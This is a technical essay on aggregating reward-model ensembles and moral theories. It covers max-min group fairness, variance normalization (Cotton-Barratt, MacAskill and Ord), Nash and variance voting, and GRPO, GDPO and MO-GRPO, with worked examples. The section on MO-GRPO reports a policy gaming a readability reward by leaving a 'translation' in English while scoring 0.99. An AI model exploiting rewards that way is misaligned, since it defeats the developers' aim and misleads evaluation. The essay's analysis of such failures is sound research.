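These results don't show whether the lowest-scoring group is the one that most needs help. Mukherjee and colleagues state a lemma that the lowest-scoring group is the one whose own optimal policy is most spread out over different responses. The lemma can't hold for every choice of zero point, because adding a constant to a group's scores can move that group out of last place without changing its optimal policy. But it points to a real risk that max-min training favours groups with weak or inconsistent preferences.

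Suppose group A prefers style a by 5 points, group B prefers style b by 0.5, and the policy uses style a with probability q. If each group's less favoured style scores zero, their average scores are 5q and 0.5 · (1 − q). Ignoring the KL penalty, the lower of the two averages is highest when they are equal, at q = 1/11. The policy then uses style a 9% of the time and style b 91%, even though group A's raters choose style a in 99% of comparisons and group B's raters choose style b in only 62%. The ensemble member with the smaller score gaps prevails, which is the reverse of swamping.

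If each group's favourite style counts as zero instead, the average scores become −5 · (1 − q) and −0.5q, and the best q under max-min is 10/11. No rater's preferences have changed, but the policy now uses style a 91% of the time. A raw average would choose style a under either convention. Max-min training depends on comparing how well off the groups are, and Bradley–Terry scores don't provide a basis for that comparison.

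Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the problem of the zero by comparing the groups' training losses instead of their scores. They repeatedly raise the weight of groups with high losses, which improved results for the worst-served groups on survey data from several countries. But a group's loss also depends on how consistently its raters choose. If they choose one response in 73% of comparisons, the average loss on such pairs can't fall below 0.58, however good the model is. If they choose it in 99%, the minimum is 0.06. A group may therefore keep a high weight even when there is nothing left to learn about it. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the worst-case objective can be too conservative, and they also try mixing it with the ordinary average.

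Another approach puts all groups on a common scale by design. *APPA* (2026) gives each group a reward between 0 and 1 on every question, and reports both the average and the minimum across groups. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that adapting the weights to each group's past results gave the most equal scores, with little loss in average performance. A common scale makes it possible to compare how well answers fit each group's preferences, but a score of 0.7 may mean a slightly wrong tone for one group and offensive answers for another.

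*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead compares each group's result with the best it could have had from any single policy. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best possible average was 1.08 times what it received, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignored groups. This standard is more sensible than taking the lowest score, because a group that is hard to please doesn't automatically come last. However, the policy could see which groups a person belonged to and recommend different coffees to different people, which works for coffee and for tone but not for a rule that has to be the same for everyone.

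### When a veto is worth having

Max-min training also disregards the size of each group. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that an average can favour a policy that sacrifices a small set of preferences, while a minimum always takes the set into account, however small it is. The paper presents this as a defect of averages, but the same property of minimums means that one person in a million, if worst off, can block a policy that is better for everybody else, even if the benefit to the others is a thousand times as large as that person's loss.

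Some arguments for max-min training don't require such an extreme rule. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that the training objective should not systematically disadvantage any group, but that principle doesn't imply that the group with the lowest score should always decide the outcome. *Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a family of rules between the average and the minimum. These let a developer give extra weight to the worst off and still count the others, though how much extra weight to give is a moral choice.

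A veto makes more sense for a member that detects serious harm. If a response recommends a fatal dose of a medicine, it shouldn't matter that nine other members score its style highly. The veto is justified when the member reliably detects the harm, the harm is much worse than losing one good response, and an acceptable alternative is usually available. Reliability matters more as more members get vetoes. If each member wrongly rejects 1% of good responses, independently of the others, five members with vetoes reject about 5% of them and fifty reject about 39%.

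Even then, taking the minimum over all members is a poor way to provide the veto, because the harm detector's score determines the choice between two harmless responses whenever it happens to be lowest. It is better to remove responses that the detector scores below a fixed threshold and rank the rest by a weighted mean. *Position* (2026) recommends this order for alignment in general, setting a non-negotiable floor first and accommodating different values only above it. The paper acknowledges that this floor rules out many preferences people have, so the developer must be able to defend it to those people.

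A threshold also needs a fallback for prompts where no response passes. The usual fallback is to refuse, but refusing can be dangerous in a medical emergency, and a second detector might rightly reject the refusal. The developer then faces the same deadlock as someone who gives some credence to two conflicting absolute prohibitions, and has to compare the harms after all.

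## Giving members equal influence by equalizing variance

Clipping stops one enormous gap from determining a choice, but a member whose gaps are five times as large as the others' can still determine most choices. Rescaling every member's scores before adding them is a more thorough remedy. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend such rescaling for moral theories. They base it on a principle of equal say, which holds that theories in which an agent has equal credence should have equal influence over what she does.

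For example, giving average and total utilitarianism equal say requires a scale that favours neither. The exchange rate between their units depends on the population size at which an agent treats those units as equal. Total utilitarianism determines almost every real choice that affects population size if the agent sets that point at one inhabitant, and average utilitarianism does if the agent sets it at 10^100.

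### Six measures of spread

Each proposal divides a theory's values by some measure of how far apart they are. Ted Lockhart proposed the range. Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli thought that choice was arbitrary. Sen suggested mean-min as an equally justified alternative, and Sepielli suggested max-mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord added the other three measures in the table below.

The results depend on the shape of a theory. Suppose that each of four theories rates ten options between 0 and 1. A bipolar theory gives five options 1 and five 0, as a rule would if it only separated the permitted from the forbidden. An outlier theory gives one option 1, one option 0 and the other eight 0.5. A top-heavy theory gives nine options 1 and one option 0, and a bottom-heavy theory does the reverse. After rescaling, the gaps between the best and worst options are:

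| Normalization | Quantity made equal | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | Best minus mean | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 2 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | Average distance from the median | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
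| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two random options | 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, but max-mean makes one theory's gap nine times as large as the other's, and mean-min does the reverse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods for this reason.

Equalizing ranges passes that test but favours bipolar theories. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a version of utilitarianism on which no outcome can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than the same number of lives spent in agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the whole distance between utilitarianism's best and worst outcomes. Her family's lives are a minute fraction of that distance, so she must not lie,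 even though the rule was meant to prevent this kind of fanaticism. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that the same would be true if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

Equalizing variance gives a more sensible answer because most options are far from the highest and lowest values that utilitarianism assigns. Suppose that the standard deviation of utilitarian value across the agent's options is ten lives, and that half of the options involve a lie. Lying then loses 2 units on the absolutist theory, and saving a family of four gains 0.4 units on utilitarianism. The agent should lie to save the family unless her credence in absolutism is above 17%.

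### The arguments for variance

Cases like these rule out every candidate except variance and the two measures in the last rows of the table. To choose among these three, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues try to define influence mathematically.

Their first definition starts from an indifferent theory, which gives every option the same value and therefore never affects a decision. They treat a theory's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space and measure its distance from the nearest indifferent theory. That nearest theory gives every option the original theory's mean value, and the straight-line distance to it is √n times the standard deviation. Setting these distances equal therefore equalizes variance. But this result depends on the definition of distance. If distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, the same argument leads to equalizing the mean absolute deviation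 from the median. If it is the largest single difference, the argument leads back to equalizing the range.

The second definition is based on voting power. Suppose an agent does not yet know how she will divide her credence among theories, and then gives one theory a tiny amount more. This reverses a choice between options A and B only if the two were almost tied, and the chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between the values that the theory assigns to A and B. If influence means the chance of changing the decision, equal influence requires equal mean absolute differences. But the gain from a reversal, by the theory's measure, is also this gap, so the expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Equalizing the expected gain therefore requires equal variances, because the average squared gap between two random options is twice the variance.

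Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it follows from what they regard as the most natural version of each argument. The second argument is more persuasive because it concerns decisions rather than geometry. However, its proof assumes that options appear in a decision independently of one another. That is plainly false for a reward model used on many prompts, because an answer to a medical question appears alongside other answers to the same question.

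### Theories that have more at stake

Some theories may have higher stakes than others. Sepielli argues that fairness is no reason to hide this difference, because a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly. If a theory treats a choice as unimportant, the calculation should represent it that way.

MacAskill and colleagues accept the point for theories that can be compared, and recommend variance normalization only for those that can't. If there is no fact about how two theories' units compare, neither theory has higher stakes than the other, so rescaling misrepresents nothing. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also allow an agent who knows how her theories compare to equalize their variances, so that a theory she thinks very unlikely doesn't dictate her choices just because its stakes are enormous, though she then knowingly discounts stakes she believes are real.

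In an ensemble, the strength of the objection depends on what the members represent. Members that differ only by random seed already share a unit, so normalization has little to correct. Fairness does become an issue when members represent groups of people, and those members' scores also depend on η_i, the raters' consistency. Since η_i multiplies all of a member's scores, dividing by their standard deviation cancels it, and a group no longer gains influence merely because its raters were more consistent.

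But the division also removes information about how much the group cares overall. Suppose some responses would seriously harm one group, while another has only mild stylistic preferences. If both groups' scores have the same pattern, normalization makes them identical. Equal say is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows how much each group has at stake, but a poor one when there is good evidence that one group has far more to lose.

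### Equal variance in language-model training

Developers of language models have arrived at the same rule for practical reasons. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response. Developers who use several reward models usually add the rewards and then normalize the sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this lets the reward with the largest variance dominate. If two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

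Their method divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding. With K uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the total. They tested it on translation from English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability score at the expense of accuracy. In one case the policy avoided difficult Japanese words by writing no Japanese at all, and received a readability score of 0.99 for a supposed translation that was still in English. GPT-4o-mini, which played no part in training, compared the translations with those of the untrained models:

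| Language and model | Win rate, rewards added first | Win rate, each reward normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 71.7% |

The improvement is consistent, though the rewards don't fully explain it. For Qwen in Japanese, both training scores stayed within 0.01 of the untrained model's, so the judge must have been responding mainly to something else. Equal variance also helped partly because readability, the reward that was easy to exploit, happened to vary more than accuracy. If it had varied less, the same rescaling would have increased its influence.

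Equal variance does not guarantee equal influence when members are correlated. Ichihara and colleagues give the general formula. If two of three members have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the third is independent of both, the members' correlations with the total are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.46. If the third member instead has a correlation of −0.9 with each of the others, its correlation with the total is −0.73. A member that usually disagrees with the majority can therefore have the same variance as the others, and the total can still favor the options it scores lower most of the time.

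Rescaling can also amplify noise. Suppose that on one member's scale, real differences in quality between responses have a standard deviation of 0.1, and random error has a standard deviation of 0.3. Nine tenths of that member's variance is error, but normalization gives the member as much influence as one with reliable scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this point about single reward models, and reports that training improved without dividing by the standard deviation when rewards were noisy and closely spaced. The division made little difference with error-free rewards of 0 or 1 on mathematics problems.

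Normalization within a group hides the strength of support, as a recommender system shows. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a list of recommendations earns a reward equal to the share of responders who named an item on it. Suppose, as a worst case, that one list in a group of eight includes an item that only one of 40 responders named, and the other lists score zero. That list's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, the same as if all 40 had named the item. Training on such rewards diverged in one experiment, but in another, with a control on length, it did as well as the alternative.

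Some designers therefore choose not to equalize variance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) divides all the components of a robot's reward by one common factor, because separate factors would erase their relative sizes. That makes sense when an engineer has chosen those sizes deliberately, but less sense when the rewards come from models from different sources, since nobody chose their relative sizes.

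### Agents trained under several moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman used their simulated trolley problems to compare two rules based on equal say. They call their version of equal say "proportional say" because a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence, whatever the scale of its values.

In variance voting, the agent estimates Q_i(s, a) for each theory i. This is the total choice-worthiness, on that theory, of taking action a in situation s and then following the compromise policy. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

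c_1 · (Q_1(s, a) − μ_1(s))/σ_1 + … + c_n · (Q_n(s, a) − μ_n(s))/σ_n,

where μ_i(s) is the mean of Q_i over the actions available in s. To obtain σ_i, the agent computes the variance of Q_i over the actions in each situation, averages it across the situations it encounters, and takes the square root.

In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes for each theory. All the networks have the same budget for an episode, and at every step they can spend some of it on votes for or against any action. The agent weights each network's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to maximize its own theory's choice-worthiness in competition with the others. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own strategy.

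Nash voting and variance voting are more closely related than they look. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that Nash voting becomes variance voting if every network must cast votes that are a rescaled copy of its theory's values, and the square of each vote is deducted from its voting budget. The proof assumes that the sequence of situations is fixed. The important difference is that Nash voting lets the networks vote tactically.

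Three of the environments used these scores, where X is the number of people in the trolley's path:

| Environment | Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Switch the trolley towards 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| | Switch the trolley towards 2 people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
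| Doomsday | Switch the trolley towards 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −X | 0 |
| | Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

In the classic problem, the stakes did not affect the result of Nash voting. The theory with more credence won whether X was 2 or 10, because neither network could gain by saving votes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, the networks saved votes if little was at stake, and the decision became somewhat sensitive to X.

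Variance voting responded to the stakes even in a single problem, because σ_i comes from all the situations the agent encounters and doesn't shrink when X is small. Suppose X is spread evenly between 1 and 10, as in training, and only the trolley decision itself counts. Switching then requires a credence in utilitarianism of 84% at X = 2 and 37% at X = 10, according to a calculation by hand.

In the double problem, switching is a compromise because it is second best on both theories if X is above 2. Nash voting essentially never chose switching, because the network for whichever theory had slightly more credence could outvote the other and get its first choice. The networks sometimes compromised when they were trained against unpredictable opponents. Variance voting chose the compromise whenever the credences were fairly close. With X = 10 and normalization within this one situation, it would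 switch at any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%.

In a fourth environment, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. If it estimates the value of lying under each theory as though that theory would control the next step, it overestimates the value of lying under utilitarianism. The agent then often lies but fails to push, so it saves nobody. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided this by estimating Q_i under the compromise policy, as in the formula above.

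These experiments show how the rules behave in simple cases, but they are weak evidence about which would work better at scale. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once. Nash voting often failed to reach a stable equilibrium, and in those cases they chose the result that seemed to them closest to one.

### An option nobody wants

The doomsday environment is the classic problem with an extra option that is by far the worst on both theories. Neither variance voting nor Nash voting ever chose that option, but adding it changed many of variance voting's decisions from switching to doing nothing. Nash voting's decisions did not change.

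We can reproduce the effect by hand for X = 10 if we simplify by calculating the variance from this one situation instead of averaging over many. Without the disaster, there are two options. Utilitarianism scores them −1 and −10, with a standard deviation of 4.5, so normalization reduces the gap between them from 9 to 2. Deontology scores them −1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its gap increases from 1 to 2. The gaps are now equal, so the agent should switch if she has more than 50% credence in utilitarianism.

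Adding the disaster increases both standard deviations, but that of utilitarianism far more:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for switching, doing nothing, disaster | −1, −10, −300 | −1, 0, −10 |
| Standard deviation | 138.9 | 4.50 |
| Gap between switching and doing nothing | 9 | 1 |
| The same gap after normalization | 0.065 | 0.222 |

An agent with credence c in utilitarianism should now switch only if 0.065 · c is greater than 0.222 · (1 − c), so c must be above about 77%. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism would switch if there were no disaster button, but do nothing if there were one, even though the button is no use to her on either theory.

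Choosing another of the six normalizations doesn't help. They all give a threshold of 50% without the disaster and between 75% and 78% with it. The extra option doesn't affect a sum of the raw scores, but that sum's threshold of 10% depends on treating the two units as equal.

Ecoffet and Lehman argue that ignoring any option that every theory ranks below some other one would not fully solve the problem, because a third theory with a tiny credence might favour the disaster, and the option would then have to be included again. They suspect that Arrow's theorem rules out a complete solution. As they apply it, a deterministic rule cannot both respect unanimous preferences and be unaffected by irrelevant options unless one theory always determines the outcome. Variance voting respects unanimity but is affected by irrelevant options. They conjecture that Nash voting, which was immune in this example,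 violates unanimity instead.

### One terrible response

In an ensemble, an option nobody wants corresponds to a terrible response that happens to be sampled. Suppose a policy produces eight responses to a prompt, and two equally weighted members score them, one for safety and one for style. On seven of the responses, each member's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Two of these seven are responses a and b. The safety member scores a 2 points above b, and the style member scores b 1 point above a. If the developer normalizes over these seven, a ranks above b because its 2-point lead on safety outweighs b's 1-point lead on style.

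The eighth response contains dangerous instructions in ordinary prose. The safety member scores it −20 and the style member scores it 0. The safety member's standard deviation over all eight responses is 6.7, and dividing by it shrinks that member's gap between a and b from 2 to 0.30. The style member's gap is 1.07, so b now wins. By scoring the eighth response so low, the safety member has lost most of its influence over how the other seven are ranked.

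*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for a single reward. As one response's reward in a group of G goes to minus infinity, its normalized value approaches −√(G − 1), every other response's approaches 1/√(G − 1), and the gaps between the others vanish. In a group of eight, the limits are −2.65 and 0.38. Training therefore still pushes the policy away from the terrible response, but the policy learns less from the differences among the others. This problem should fade as terrible responses become rare, unless the prompts keep producing them.

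They also prove that replacing the mean with a more robust centre doesn't solve the problem, because the outlier still inflates the standard deviation. They therefore limit how far each reward can be from the centre before they compute the spread. In the example, replacing −20 with −3 would leave the safety member with a gap of 1.5, enough for a to win. This protects the member's influence over ordinary responses, but it treats a dangerous response as only moderately bad.

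### Choosing the reference responses

Variance depends on the set of options and the weight given to each. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories have the same variance, 54, over four options. If the agent discovers that one option is really two equivalent ones, such as pushing a switch to the left or to the right, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Nothing of moral importance has changed, but the second theory now has to be scaled down. They solve this with a measure, which gives each option a size. When an option is split, its parts share its size, so the variances stay the same.

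A measure keeps the calculation consistent, but someone has to choose it. In the example of the murderer at the door, half of the agent's options involved a lie, and the lie was permissible if her credence in absolutism was below 17%. If only one option in a thousand involves a lie, absolutism's variance is smaller, rescaling makes each lie count for more, and the threshold falls to 1.2%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the probabilities of facing each option that the agent would have assigned before she had any evidence. These probabilities don't change as she learns, but two people may start with different ones.

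Sampling seems to give an ensemble a measure automatically, since common responses appear more often than rare ones, but this measure depends on the policy, which changes during training. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which such changes prevent variance voting from ever settling. Two theories have equal credence, and whichever action the agent takes first leads to situations in which the variance is smaller for the theory that favours the other action. Variance voting then scales that theory up, which reverses the choice, and the cycle repeats. The members of a reward model ensemble could similarly gain or lose influence as the language model trains, even though no rater has changed their mind. Measuring the variance once, on a fixed set of responses from the base policy, avoids this drift, but each member's influence then permanently depends on which responses the base policy tended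 to produce.

Developers sometimes deliberately alter the set of responses used for normalization. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) adds an imaginary response with a reward of zero when computing the mean and standard deviation. If all eight real responses have a reward of 1, each gets an advantage of zero under ordinary normalization, but 0.35 when the imaginary response is included. This is a technical convenience when there is one reward, but with several members, the scores a developer assigned to the imaginary response would affect how much influence each member has.

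Suppose two groups score responses a and b one point apart, in opposite orders. If the reference set contains only responses like these two, in equal numbers, the groups have equal influence. The developer then adds insulting responses until they make up a tenth of the set. Group 1 scores these 10 points below its average for the other responses, and group 2 scores them 2 points below its own. Group 1 now needs 80% of the weight for its preference between a and b to prevail.

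Both groups reject insults, so group 1's stronger feelings do group 2 no harm, and it is hard to see why they should reduce group 1's influence over unrelated matters. One could reply that each group has the same total influence, and group 1 has chosen to use more of it against insults. This defence is better if group 2 wants the insults, perhaps for comedy, because group 1 then gets its way against group 2's wishes. Statistics can't determine which preferences should use up a group's influence, so whoever chooses the reference responses makes a judgment about fairness.

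## Normalizing within each prompt or across all prompts

A developer who equalizes the members' variances also has to decide whether to do so within each prompt or across all prompts. Narrow normalization rescales the scores for each decision, so every theory or member has the same spread of scores on every prompt. Broad normalization gives each theory or member one scale for all decisions, based on its average variance across them. The terms come from Amartya Sen. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for the broad version, but many algorithms for training language models use something close to the narrow one.

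### Cycles and stakes

Narrow normalization can recommend B over A, C over B, and then A over C. Suppose three theories value three options as follows:

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.4) | Theory 2 (credence 0.3) | Theory 3 (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so it can only compare how much credence favours each option. Theories 1 and 3, with 70% of the credence, favour B over A. Theories 1 and 2, also with 70%, favour C over B. Theories 2 and 3, with 60%, favour A over C. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this case to prove that every narrow statistical normalization leads to cycles.

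Broad normalization can't produce a cycle, because each option has the same total whatever the alternatives are. If the numbers in the table are already on the broad scales, the totals for A, B and C are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so C beats both of the others.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't consider cycles a decisive objection. They are more concerned that narrow normalization prevents a theory from treating one decision as more important than another. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. A narrow rule gives both theories the same variance in that decision, and gives them that same variance in a decision where the utilitarian has far more at stake.

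Broad normalization would be hard for people to apply, because an agent would need to know roughly where an option lies among all the options she might ever face. With narrow normalization, she needs to know only the options in front of her. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are looking for a criterion of what is correct, not a procedure that people can follow. A developer does need a procedure, but broad normalization is easy to apply to reward models. The developer calculates one standard deviation for each member of the ensemble, using a large stored sample of prompts and responses.

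### GRPO and GDPO

Let r_ij be the score that member i gives to response j in a group of G responses to the same prompt, and let R_j be the sum of all the members' scores for response j. GRPO, the algorithm introduced in the previous section, uses the advantage

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / sd(R),

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the totals within the group. Some developers leave out the division and use R_j − mean(R). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, mention the algorithm Dr. GRPO and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. Their own method, which NVIDIA released in January 2026, normalizes each reward within the group before adding, as MO-GRPO does:

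A_j = w_1 · (r_1j − mean(r_1)) / sd(r_1) + … + w_n · (r_nj − mean(r_n)) / sd(r_n).

The w_i are optional weights. A final step, discussed below, rescales these sums across the whole training batch.

GRPO's division affects all members equally, so it never changes which response in a group has the highest total. It does equalize the influence of different prompts. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* proves that the squared advantages in a group add up to G − 1 unless the rewards are all equal. A prompt whose responses get nearly equal rewards therefore pushes the policy as hard as one whose responses get very different rewards. If the developer divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead, each prompt's share of the push is proportional to its reward variance.

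GDPO is narrow in the philosophers' sense, because the exchange rate between two members changes between prompts. In groups of two, it keeps only which response each member prefers, not how strongly. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the same observation about GRPO and the total reward. If the three theories in the table were members of an ensemble trained with groups of two, training would favour B over A, C over B and A over C. The policy could not settle on one response, because whichever became common would start losing to another. In larger groups containing all three responses, the totals would favour C.

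Liu and colleagues were addressing a different problem, that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantage. Suppose two ensemble members each score two responses 0 or 1. GRPO gives the better response an advantage of 0.71 whether one member or both score it higher. GDPO gives it 0.71 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to continuous rewards. It proves that GRPO gives responses with the same total reward the same advantage, while GDPO can give them different advantages.

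Whether GRPO loses anything here depends on whether the members share a unit. If they do, responses with equal totals are equally good, and there is no reason to tell them apart. GDPO still separates them by how unusual it is within the group to satisfy each criterion. Suppose that one of four responses satisfies only the first criterion, two satisfy only the second, and the last satisfies neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, while GDPO gives 0.63 to the first and 0.37 to each of the next two. GDPO also ignores the size of the gap between a member's scores, since scores of 0 and 100 would lead to the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

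### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, between −3 and 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other, 0 or 1, checked the format. For the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the averages over five runs were:

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
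| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

In the third row, where nobody rescaled the rewards, the correctness reward had the wider range and the model never learned the format. GRPO's division probably helped because it enlarged the format differences in groups where correctness hardly varied.

On mathematics problems, one reward was for correct answers and the other was for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Before training, it scored 29.8% but exceeded the length limit on 91.5% of its responses, compared with 6.5% after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. The differences were smaller for two larger models, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on several benchmarks. In programming, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1 to 3 points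 with two rewards. With three rewards, that share stayed about the same, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

Normalization did not make the weights work as intended. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers barely moved, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The model satisfied the length limit first because that was easier. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

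*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, also recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. It describes four attempts to use variants of GDPO, none of which beat a baseline with a single combined reward. It concludes that the simplest version, which had five rewards, fell short because normalizing each one diluted the signal for correctness. The evidence is thin, because one of the other runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory. But the explanation makes sense, since equal weighting is a poor starting point when one reward measures the goal and the others measure tidiness.

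The case for GDPO is stronger when the members deserve similar influence. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used it to train an image generator on two scores, one for faithfulness to the prompt and one from PickScore, a reward model for human preferences between images. Training on either score alone made the other worse, but training on both with GDPO improved both, and faithfulness rose by more than the 6.8% gained by training on it alone. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI caregivers for people with dementia, gives another argument for GDPO. A safety score may vary little because violations are minor or rare, and dividing by its small standard deviation ensures that it still influences training.

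### Small differences that are mostly noise

A member's scores on a prompt may also vary little because the responses are about equally good, and rescaling then amplifies noise. Broad normalization limits this effect. Suppose a member's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 on every prompt, while real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. After broad normalization, the variance of the member's scores on the second prompt is about a tenth of that on the first, whereas narrow normalization makes the two variances equal.

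*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing GRPO's division raised the win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on creative writing prompts. There was only one reward model, so the gain came from changing the balance between prompts, not between ensemble members.

The damage can be much worse when the main reward doesn't vary at all. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies AI agents that take many steps and rarely succeed. Often every attempt in a group fails, so their rewards differ only because of a tiny auxiliary reward. GRPO's division makes those differences as large as the usual gap between success and failure. In the paper's experiments, removing the division was enough to make a catastrophic training run harmless. GDPO would give the tiny reward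 full variance in every group, including those where some attempts succeed.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards. Prompts with almost no variance still changed the model substantially, although they carried hardly any useful information. Training improved when the researchers kept only the prompts with the highest variance. Applied to an ensemble's total score, however, this filter would discard some prompts on which the members strongly disagree. If one member scores a response 10 points above the alternative and another scores it 10 points below, their combined score is the same for both responses, so the prompt shows no variance.

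Some evidence also favours narrow normalization. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret GRPO's division as a way of choosing the size of each training step. If a model almost always succeeds or almost always fails on a prompt, the reward varies little, and they prove that the objective also curves little there, so a larger step is safe. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. After 300 steps, the model trained with division by each prompt's standard deviation scored higher than the one trained without division, by about 3 points on easier problems and 7 on harder ones. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation also beat dividing by that of the whole batch. With a larger model that could already solve most of the problems, the methods tied.

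These were single rewards of 0 or 1, for which narrow normalization does little harm. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that in a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation of such a reward lies between 0.35 and 0.54. Dividing by it changes the relative weight of two such prompts by at most a factor of 1.5, but the spread of a reward model's scores has no such limits.

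The division can also affect more than the speed of learning. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines a diversity bonus, where a response's reward depends on the others in its group. With four responses per group, the division changed the predicted final share of one answer from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. Even without such a bonus, rescaling each ensemble member separately can change the result, because it can change which response has the highest total.

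### A policy that is worse for both members

Consider an ensemble of two equally weighted members, A and B, whose scores share a unit. Two prompts are equally common, and each has three possible responses:

| | Prompt 1: a | Prompt 1: b | Prompt 1: d | Prompt 2: a | Prompt 2: b | Prompt 2: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Member B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | −100 |

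The gap between the scores for responses a and b is far larger for member A on prompt 1 and for member B on prompt 2. Suppose the developer normalizes narrowly, within each prompt, counting each response once. On prompt 1, the terrible response d raises the standard deviation of member A's scores to 49.7, so its 10-point gap in favor of a shrinks to 0.20. Member B's standard deviation is only 0.41, so its 1-point gap in favor of b grows to 2.45, and b wins. On prompt 2, the members' positions are reversed and a wins.

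Each member now gets a total of 1, with 0 on the prompt where its scores differ more and 1 on the other. If the policy instead chose a on prompt 1 and b on prompt 2, each member would get 10. Narrow normalization has selected a policy that both members score far lower than an available alternative.

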